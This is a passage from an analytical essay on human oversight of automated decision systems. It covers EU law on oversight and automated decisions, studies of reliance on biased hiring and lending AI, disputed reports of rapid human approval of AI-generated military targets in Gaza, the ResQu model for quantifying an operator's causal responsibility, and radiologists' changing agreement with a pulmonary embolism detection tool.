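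*Constitutive vs. Corrective*, by Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, explains how an arrangement can satisfy one rule and fail the other. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process would produce a decision anyway but she can stop or change it.

Suppose a bank sends no refusal until its officer clicks "approve", and she clicks 200 times a day without opening the files. Because each refusal needs her approval, the refusals are not solely automated on the wording of Article 22. But she cannot notice a wrong score without opening the files, so nobody is effectively overseeing the system as Article 14 requires. Now suppose another bank sends refusals automatically after 24 hours unless its officer intervenes. She has the time and training to investigate suspicious cases, and she stops the bad refusals. This may well be effective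 oversight, but most refusals take effect without anyone having decided them, which Article 22 restricts.

The contrast is less sharp in practice. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement under Article 22 to be more than a token gesture, so the officer who clicks 200 times a day might not satisfy that rule either. Article 14 also seems to let overseers make the decisions themselves, since it mentions systems that give people recommendations. Baum and Laux do not claim to interpret the Act's own terms. They accept that one person can be both gate and switch, but they regard this as a conflict of roles that needs a remedy, such as a second overseer outside the process or an interface that shows the officer where her judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

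In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. Article 22 can therefore apply to the agency's scoring even though the lender chooses whether to grant the loan and an officer signs the refusal.

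How strongly the lender draws on the score is a question of fact. The obvious evidence is how often a low score leads to a refusal, but that rate, like an override rate, is weak evidence on its own.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes a similar position in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to presume that the system is operating autonomously and to add effective oversight. This is practical advice, not an interpretation of the law. One of the publication's examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating.

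### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight keeps a discriminatory AI from affecting decisions (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). They first needed applicants whose real performance they knew, so they recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany and gave them five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. Each person also received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and then chose how much to give back to the lender. The researchers used the addition task to represent job performance and the amount returned to represent loan repayment.

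The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model to predict who would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality and were less accurate, at 84.5% against about 91%. However, the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a separate test.

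In the main experiment, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. A third of them decided alone, a third saw grades from a fair model and a third saw grades from a generic one. Participants earned more if an applicant they had chosen had performed well. Before choosing, they stated which characteristics mattered to them and what type of applicant they preferred. The researchers then estimated how much an applicant's gender and nationality affected the choice after accounting for the other characteristics.

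Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Picking one of two applicants at random would match the advice about half the time, so these professionals were far from approving whatever the AI proposed. Yet the generic AI shifted their choices against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias, which here meant bias against men, but did not reduce bias by nationality. Germans had said they preferred German applicants and Italians had said they preferred Italian ones, and participants acted on their own preferences as much with an AI as without one.

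The result casts doubt on whether Article 14's clause on over-reliance would work. The researchers had told participants who used the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants followed it as often as others followed the fair AI.

Participants may have seen the bias but been unwilling to correct it. The generic AI was more accurate and participants earned more for good choices, so following it could be profitable. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Participants may have lacked fitting intentions, the condition that Sterz and colleagues found largely missing from Article 14. However, the stakes were small, and each person made only twelve choices, too few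 to show how reliance changes with long use.

### Does an oversight rule protect people or the system?

Ben Green had already argued that rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies then create a false sense of security, which legitimises flawed systems and lets agencies and vendors avoid answering for their faults. For example, an agency that might have had to abandon an unreliable risk score can adopt it and point to the official who has the final say. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before they begin.

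The official can be blamed for a failure over which she had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. For example, a bank that has lent on bad scores for a year might discipline the officer who approved the loans, even though it gave her no time to check them.

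The AI Act partly answers both. Article 26 places the duty on the bank, which must give its officer authority and support, so if she fails, that may be evidence that the bank failed too. The bank could still blame her internally. Besides oversight, the Act requires providers to meet standards for data, accuracy and risk management. But it does not require the evidence Green wants that the particular people assigned to oversee a system can catch its errors.

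Walter (2023) recommended using human overseers only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also describes successes, such as child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice. These mixed results are a good argument for testing each case, since neither Green's pessimism nor the Act's optimism will be right everywhere.

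Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. They accept that oversight can become symbolic and that overseers can become scapegoats, and they propose, in part, to divide the work into several layers. In a bank, the loan officer would correct individual scores in real time, an analyst would look for patterns across thousands of decisions and have the software retrained if necessary, and a compliance officer would enforce the law. The Joint Research Centre's results support this division. No single choice between two applicants reveals a bias against women, so a recruiter working case by case could hardly detect it, but an analyst with all the decisions could.

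Adding people can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches could create the same risk, although its requirement that each person verify the match separately should reduce it.

Gaube and colleagues' harm-based standard meets much of Green's objection, because an overseer who changes nothing would fail it even with complete paperwork. But whether overseers pass depends on what their decisions are compared with. The Joint Research Centre compared professionals who used the generic AI with professionals who had none, and found that the AI made their choices worse for women. If it had compared the AI's users with the AI deciding alone, the users might have looked like a useful safeguard, since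 they went against its advice in 45% of cases. The first comparison helps an employer decide whether to adopt the AI, and the second helps it decide whether to keep a person in charge of it.

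## Military target recommendations approved in seconds

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, but armies also cite human approval as a safeguard. One much-disputed example comes from Gaza. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign in which intelligence officers used software to help find targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes one such program. The article is based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who said they had worked with AI-generated targets. The Israeli military rejects much of their account.

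### What the officers and the military said

According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its developers had trained it on data about known members, and it looked for the same characteristics in the rest of the population. People rated above a threshold were listed as potential targets, and the list held 37,000 people at its peak. Another system, The Gospel, listed buildings to attack, and a tool called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military used a tool that tracked people in this way, but could not document when or where the military used any of these systems.

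At first, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and judged that about 90% belonged to Hamas. From then on, officers were to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order. They did not have to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

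A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. estimated that he spent about 20 seconds on each suspected junior militant and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, which he could tell from the voice. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. Each strike also needed an estimate of how many civilians it would kill, but B. said that in checking identity he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Abraham later said in an interview for +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that this check and the civilian estimate remained the only supervision for many months.

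The Israeli military (IDF) gave a very different account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it has no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that appearing in it did not make someone a confirmed militant who could be attacked. It said its directives require an analyst to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition. The IDF also said that it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, and it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

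One part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a public presentation given in 2023 by an Israeli officer, the head of AI at the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The IDF may mean that a rating alone does not identify anyone, which would fit the officer's remark, quoted by Abraham, that people make the final decisions. But the presentation took place before the war, so it does not show how officers treated the ratings during the war.

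The IDF's statement mostly describes what its directives require, while the six officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate if commanders allowed officers to skip the required examination. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, though it finds evidence that the military valued speed over accuracy.

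### What an approver can check in twenty seconds

Listening for a man's voice catches only one kind of error. B. would have noticed if a Hamas member had given his phone to his wife, but if the phone had gone to his son or brother, B. would have heard a man and approved the strike. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this second kind.

To catch them, an approver needs evidence that does not depend on the phone, such as a second source who knows where the suspect is. Human Rights Watch points out that people in a war often change phones or numbers, and that phone location data is not accurate enough to show that a particular person is in a particular place. The officers could perhaps have opened the raw intelligence behind a rating, but nobody can read and compare several sources in 20 seconds. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, B. had the power to stop a strike but lacked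 epistemic access to the most common reason for stopping it.

A quick approval may still follow a careful check. A senior radiologist, for example, may countersign a report in seconds because a colleague has just spent half an hour on the scan. The relevant measure is therefore the total time that people spend examining a case after the software makes its recommendation. A very low total rules out a careful check, but total time alone cannot prove that anyone made one.

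The two accounts of Lavender conflict over whether an analyst independently verified each target before B.'s 20-second review. The IDF's directives require that check, and if it took place, B.'s review would be a formality at the end of a longer process. The officers say that no analyst did this for junior suspects. *NAZA's allegation of a system* (Grobman, 2026) defends the military against similar testimony by arguing that intelligence and damage estimates were inputs to decisions and not the decisions themselves. That fairly describes a chain of command, but it answers the officers only if someone further along the chain checked who the target was. A commander who weighs a target's importance against the neighbours' lives normally assumes that the target has been correctly identified as a militant.

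### How many reviewers would a proper check need?

If C cases arrive each day, each check takes m minutes, and a reviewer can work for T minutes a day, the army needs C × m / T reviewers.

The inputs here are illustrative. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites the army's own figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Many of these targets were buildings or came from other sources, so the figure is only a guide to the pace of the war. T is set at 360 minutes, or six hours of concentrated work. The times per check are assumptions, except for B.'s 20 seconds.

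| Time per check | Cases per reviewer per hour | Reviewers needed for 430 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 2 | 36 |
| 2 hours | 0.5 | 144 |
| 8 hours | 0.125 | 574 |

If half an hour is enough, 36 analysts could check every case. That is a small number for an army fighting a major war, so the lack of time would have been a choice. The traditional procedure was much slower because officers had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior militant, find out where he lived and establish when he was at home. If that took eight hours of work per person, the army would have had to assign 574 analysts to this work alone or carry out fewer strikes.

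B.'s figures also suggest that the queue was not the main reason his checks were short. Sixty cases at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. If he had spread them over six hours, he could have spent six minutes on each, although he may have had other duties. Another officer defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that in war one accepts the software's margin of error. On that view, the checks took 20 seconds because the procedure required no more.

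### What happened after a refusal

An approver could still stop a strike and spare the people in the house, but this did little to slow the bombing. An officer Abraham calls C. said that when an attack did not go ahead, they moved straight on to the next target because another 36,000 were waiting.

B. described constant pressure from above for more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Lowering it brought in police officers and civil defence workers. If approvers had begun to reject a third of the names, the same pressure would probably have pushed the threshold down further, and the replacements would have been more likely to be mistakes. This feedback loop regulates the number of strikes and not the number of errors, so an individual officer who became more careful would have been working against it.

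### Newer testimony about the human role

In September 2026, Abraham and his co-director Rachel Szor released *‘NAZA’*, a documentary based on interviews with 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. They describe an officer who, in hundreds of cases, knew that a family was in the house going about its ordinary life, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the strike.

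If that account is accurate, more time would not have helped, because the officer already knew what the strike would do. Such a case is quite different from B.'s, because the officer had both the power to stop the strike and the relevant facts, and the objection is to what he and his commanders were trying to achieve.

The army rejected the film's testimonies, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). Zlochin's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (2026) doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* is sympathetic to the military but helps narrow the disagreement. Both sides accept that the army estimated civilian deaths before strikes. They disagree about how many deaths it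 allowed, how reliable the estimates were and what happened when an estimate came close to the limit.

Testimony from more soldiers strengthens the evidence but cannot replace records. The software's logs, if they exist, could show how long each approver had a case open, which intelligence files they consulted and how often they rejected a recommendation.

Evidence from other wars has the same gap. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia under Project Maven. It found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that such tools make war more precise. But the number of strikes or the rules for them may have changed at the same time, and casualty totals do not show what the people approving the strikes checked. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can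 authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the problem of speed at a hearing in Washington that September.

### Control exercised before the decision

Commanders can also control strikes before an approver sees any name. They decide who counts as a target, how high a person's rating must be, how many bystanders a strike may kill and when the bombing stops. They can spend days on such a decision and consult lawyers, and the decision then applies to every case without adding to anyone's workload.

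The officers' testimony suggests that these limits can strongly affect how many strikes go ahead. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. B. said the limit fell to five after about a week, which made attacks very difficult because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home, and that the army then raised it again. The IDF denies that it approves civilian harm by category. But if B. is right, lowering the limit probably prevented far more strikes than all of his 20-second checks.

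Setting limits early also helps with accountability. A commander who sets the threshold is more likely to satisfy the tracing condition than an officer who listens to targets' voices, and it is harder to shift the commander's blame onto that officer as a moral crumple zone. This depends on senior people making the choices. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision for someone at his level.

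However, rules made in advance cannot establish the facts of a particular case. An officer can apply a limit of five civilian deaths without knowing that the man with the phone is the suspect's brother. The limit also depends on a correct count of the people in the house, and Abraham reports that automated software miscounted them. On several occasions, officers had not verified the target's location in real time, and he was not at home. Matías Rott, an intelligence expert quoted in the Jerusalem Post, explains that AI can help planners choose a weapon and a direction of attack that spare the building next door. That may well save lives, but it does not protect a man whom the software has wrongly marked.

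The sample behind the 90% accuracy figure has the same limitation. If it contained 300 people, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to judge the list as a whole. A 10% error rate across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, but an approver could not use the sample to identify them. The army also could not safely apply the figure to a different list, so it would have had to draw and hand-check a new sample each time it lowered the threshold or widened its definition of a militant.

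## A formula for the operator's share in a decision

B., the Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval, was estimating his own contribution to a decision. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018), two engineers from Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to calculate what an operator actually contributes to a result, which they call her causal responsibility. They distinguish it from her role responsibility, the duties that others hold her accountable for. They illustrate the model with a weapon that identifies targets and involves a person before it fires.

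### Uncertainty in bits

The measure uses entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will usually be right, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

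H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Conditional entropy, written H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who already knows Y.

Let Z be the action that the person and the automation together produce. The automation measures features of the situation (Y₁ to Yₘ), analyses them (Yₐ) and selects an action (Yₛ). Douer and Meyer define the person's responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

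The denominator is the total uncertainty about the action. The numerator is the uncertainty left for someone who knows everything the automation measured, concluded and selected. The model attributes all of this remaining uncertainty to the person. The score is 0 if the automation completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of the automation.

When an aid gives one of two answers, Y, and a person makes the final choice, X, the formula becomes

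Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two answers taken together.

Suppose a factory inspector accepts or rejects parts, and a camera system labels half of them defective. She follows the system for 90% of the parts it labels defective and 90% of those it labels sound, so she rejects half of all parts and H(X) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the system's label, her choice is as predictable as the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so H(X | Y) is 0.47 bits and her share is 0.47. If she follows the system for 99% of the parts with each label, her share falls to 0.08.

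### Influence and good influence

An inspector who ignores the camera and flips a coin scores 1, because her choice doesn't depend on the camera's recommendation. An inspector who always does the opposite of the recommendation scores 0, even though she overrides it every time, because it fully determines her choice.

The score also does not distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Suppose the camera classifies 500 of 1,000 parts as defective and the rest as good, and is wrong about 50 parts in each group. Two inspectors each override 50 parts in each group, and both score 0.47. The first overrides exactly the camera's errors and makes no mistakes. The second chooses parts at random. She can expect to correct about 10 errors and spoil about 90 correct answers, which leaves about 180 mistakes, compared with 100 for the camera alone.

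An operator can also have good control and a low score. If the inspector and the camera both classify nearly every part correctly, they will nearly always agree. Her score is then close to 0 even if she examines every part and would catch any error. Douer and Meyer call what they measure the person's "unique" contribution, which is accurate because the score leaves out whatever the camera's answers already predict. Like an override rate, though, the score is weak evidence of what she would do if the camera were wrong.

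Measures of influence over AI-written text have the same limitation. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) divides the information the text shares with the person's input by the total information in the text. Someone who supplies many specific but false details could therefore score highly. A cruder coefficient, proposed for long sessions with a language model, uses shares of tokens, the short pieces of text the model processes.

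### What a rational operator would contribute

Douer and Meyer also wanted to predict an operator's share before anyone builds the system, so they used signal detection theory. It describes a detector, human or machine, by its sensitivity and its criterion. Sensitivity is how well the detector can tell a target from something that only resembles one. The criterion is how much evidence it needs before it reports a target. Douer and Meyer assumed that the operator is perfectly rational, knows how accurate the aid is, and has her own evidence, separate from the aid's.

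Under these assumptions, they proved that the operator's share rises with her own sensitivity and falls with the aid's. In their numerical example, her share is below 20% once the aid is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and very close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. Her share can be larger if she and the aid's designers have different priorities. When the aid is three times as sensitive but its criterion differs from hers by a factor of more than ten, a rational operator's share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. The aid is good at detecting targets, but its criterion is set for a trade-off between the two kinds of mistake that she does not accept.

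The model gives the same share whether a weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless she stops it, provided that she has the same information and time plays no role. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) adapts the model to account for how designers present the automation's role, and tests it with 400 participants. In the experiment, however, people who supervised automation that made the decisions tended to contribute less than people whom the automation only advised. This somewhat supports Baum and Laux's distinction between a person who must act for a decision to be made and one who can only correct it.

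### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of students in two laboratory experiments. The students played quality inspectors. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, and the defective items, 40% of them all, tended to be taller than the good ones. A red or green square showed the aid's classification. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. After each decision, they saw on the screen whether they had been right.

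Douer and Meyer set the students' sensitivity by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. A weak detector, human or machine, could classify about 69% of items correctly on its own, and a strong one about 87%. Sixty students took part in the first experiment, half as weak detectors and half as strong ones. Each completed 100 trials with a weak aid and 100 with a strong aid, and the first 50 trials with each aid were for practice.

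In the second experiment, 30 weak students used two strong aids. One had the same priorities as the students. The other was very cautious. It caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of good ones. After using each aid, students rated statements about their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Students | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
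| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, same priorities | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predictions were roughly right except when weak students used a strong aid that shared their priorities. These students should have followed the aid almost all the time, but they overestimated their own ability and kept a share in the decision nearly four times as large as predicted. This made their decisions worse. In the first experiment, student and aid together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so these students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the coloured square. Their high score was therefore not a sign of good oversight.

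Students' ratings of their own contribution followed the measured share fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six averages in the table. But strong students with a weak aid rated their contribution 4.9, while weak students with the cautious aid rated theirs 4.2, even though both groups had a measured share of 85%. A statistical analysis of both experiments found that the ratings depended more on how good students thought the aid was than on how much they had actually contributed.

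Even so, the students judged their influence much better than the drivers in the Delft simulator, whose ratings mostly had no clear relation to their behaviour. One likely reason is that the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Loan officers and radiologists seldom get such feedback, so they may judge their influence less accurately. The students also came mostly from one engineering faculty and used each aid only briefly.

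Operators and the people who watch them make different mistakes when judging the operator's contribution. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) had 30 students do the same kind of task while 30 others each watched one of them. The two groups mostly agreed on how much the operator and the aid had each contributed, but those doing the task tended to blame bad results more on the aid than on their own limits, while the observers gave too little weight to the aid's quality.

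### Judging a single decision

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, an operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor in one of the 30 tanks fails and reports a full tank as empty, so 99.975% of alerts are correct. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about 90% of the time. With these figures, even when an operator believes the tank still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Checking the tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a tank that still holds milk costs 5,040 on average. For an operator who doubts the alert, the expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and 11 for flushing. A rational operator therefore always obeys the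 alert, and the operator's share is zero.

The researchers then told five employees about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the worker in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker held him largely or fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but see them as a sign that managers may blame operators who were right to trust the automation.

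The supervisor had a point, though. A colleague had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts four hours. The operator could have called that colleague, which would have been quicker than climbing the tank. The calculation uses an operator's average memory for the state of a tank, so it leaves out the much stronger evidence available in this case.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) later proposed two measures for single events, whose records are not enough to calculate entropy. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the operator. It compares the probabilities she should have assigned given all the evidence with those supported by the aid's output alone and by her own observations alone. The second, called reasonability, compares the expected value of her choice with that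 of the best available choice.

Suppose an operator must spot fraudulent payments, which make up one payment in five. With the numbers in their example, the probability of fraud is 72% given the alert alone, 1% given the operator's own evidence alone, and 8% given both. Her share of the information is 79%. If she dismisses the alert and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, her reasonability is still 1, the highest possible score, because dismissing the alert was the better choice on the evidence she had.

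Reasonability comes much closer to measuring good influence, since someone who decides by flipping a coin will often make choices that score near zero. But it requires an investigator to reconstruct what the operator saw and to put numbers on the value of each result. The score also depends on the units, because the formula is e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is expected value. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the slightly worse option scores 78%. Using units a tenth of the size would multiply every value by ten and lower that score to less than 10%.

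Other researchers ask whether a bad result would have happened anyway, instead of dividing up influence. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to blaming whoever contributed most. They consider systems in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. If a person working alone would have avoided the error, they hold the AI and the designers of the hand-over rule responsible. If the AI had passed on the case and the person would have made the same error alone, they hold the person responsible. This allows for human ability but deals awkwardly with automation bias. If a reviewer got a case wrong only because she saw the AI's suggestion, the hand-over rule would be blamed even though it had worked.

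### A score that assumes nothing changes

Douer and Meyer state that the original measure requires the combined system of person and automation to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same throughout the period, and ergodic, meaning that a long enough record of it reveals those probabilities. They leave out the time a decision takes. They also assume no noise inside the system, so a slip of the mouse counts as part of the operator's contribution.

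Stationarity is the most serious restriction for studying stable control. Suppose the factory inspector follows the camera in 80% of cases from January to June and in every case from July to December. Over the whole year she follows it 90% of the time and scores 0.47, the same as a colleague who follows it 90% of the time every month. Calculated separately for each half of the year, her score is 0.72 for the first and 0 for the second.

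When a system is changing, Douer and Meyer advise calculating the score repeatedly to see whether it settles. They wanted a reliable estimate of a steady state, and in the laboratory they had students practise until the effects of learning wore off. An employer could instead use the same series of scores to find out when an operator's behaviour changed.

This would require a complete log, with dates, of the aid's outputs and the operator's decisions, including cases the aid did not flag. If the aid gives the same answer in every logged case, knowing that answer removes no uncertainty about the operator's decisions, and an operator who rejects even one case scores 1. B. saw only people whom Lavender had marked. If an analyst recorded Lavender's output simply as "marked", B. would appear fully responsible for the decisions once he had rejected one woman.

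Each period also has to contain enough cases. If an inspector's true rate of following the camera is 99%, a batch of 100 parts will usually contain between zero and three overrides, so her score could be anything from 0 to 0.19 by chance. With 2,000 parts, the score would usually fall between 0.05 and 0.11. But a period long enough to give a precise score may be too long for her behaviour to stay constant.

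Even precise measurements over time would not show why an operator's share had changed. Douer and Meyer prove that a rational operator's share falls both when her ability declines and when the aid improves. Falling override rates, such as those in a hospital's scans for blood clots in the lungs, could also have either cause. To tell the causes apart, the employer would need to know which decisions were correct, when the supplier updated the aid, and whether the mix of cases had changed. It could also give operators the same kind of test cases every few months, with the same proportion of wrong advice, so that a change in their scores would more likely come from the operators.

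*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) drops the assumption of stationarity. Its model instead uses the strength of causation and follows a decision whose conditions change over time. In the paper's test case, automation has a major influence only if it is highly sensitive and the person is not, since even excellent automation is unlikely to sway a person who detects things well. The person's responsibility is therefore strongly affected by changes in her own ability, for instance through fatigue, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff". If real operators behave like this, an inspector could lose most of her influence during one long shift, and a score calculated monthly would not show it.

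## Pulmonary embolism scans: five years of agreeing and disagreeing with an AI

Hospital records of scans for pulmonary embolism show how hard it is to tell why operators override an aid less often over time. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. It kills more than 30% of untreated patients and fewer than 10% of treated ones. Doctors who suspect a clot order a CT scan with a dye that makes the blood vessels look white. A radiologist then searches hundreds of cross-sections for dark gaps where a clot keeps the dye out.

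In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied this work at a large academic health system in the United States. Their data cover 117,063 scans from May 2012 to August 2024, signed by 389 radiologists. Eight sites introduced the same AI tool, the three largest in August and September 2019 and the others between July 2020 and July 2022.

If the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows a bright orange alert with the key image, on which a heat map highlights the suspicious region. If it detects no clot, the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. In practice, radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the tool mostly served as a second reader while they were already looking.

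### How often radiologists agreed

On average, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans the AI flagged and found none in 97% of those it did not flag. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative answers more readily than its positive ones.

But a gap like this appears even between two readers who never see each other's work, because most scans contain no clot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The AI and the radiologist each detect 95% of clots and wrongly report a clot in 1.5% of the other patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI then flags about 108 scans, and the radiologist finds a clot in 83% of them. She finds no clot in 98% of the unflagged scans. The actual rates, counted across all scans, were 83.7% and 98.2%. Radiologists who ignored the AI could have produced the same overall agreement.

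Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. Throughout, they diagnosed a clot in 2–3% of the scans that the AI had not flagged.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave two main explanations open. Radiologists may have learned from flagged patients' outcomes that the tool was usually right, and so trusted it more. Or they may have developed automation bias and begun examining flagged scans less critically. The researchers add that hospitals have reasons to encourage agreement whether or not it is justified, since a radiologist who dismisses a flag and misses a clot may be sued.

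Staff turnover could also have contributed. The average radiologist in the AI period read these scans in only about 20 different months, so many of the radiologists reading scans when 12% of flags were rejected may not have been there when the rate was 30%.

Rejections may also have fallen because the AI's flags moved closer to what radiologists would have diagnosed anyway, which would fit the flat diagnosis rate. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% afterwards, with no visible change over time. The AI flagged about 107 of every 1,000 scans, so if radiologists had simply accepted more of the same flags, the fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would have added about 19 diagnoses per 1,000 scans, an increase of nearly a fifth. A different mix of patients could have hidden such an increase. The supplier improved the interface during these years, although the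 tool's core function reportedly stayed the same.

### Right and wrong rejections

Even if radiologists' behaviour did change, the override rate alone cannot distinguish learning from automation bias. Suppose the AI raises 2,500 flags, of which 300 (12%) are false, and the radiologists reject 300. The override rate is 12% whether they rejected exactly the false flags or picked 300 at random.

| Flags the radiologists reject | False flags rejected | Real clots rejected | False flags accepted | Total errors |
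|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the false ones | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
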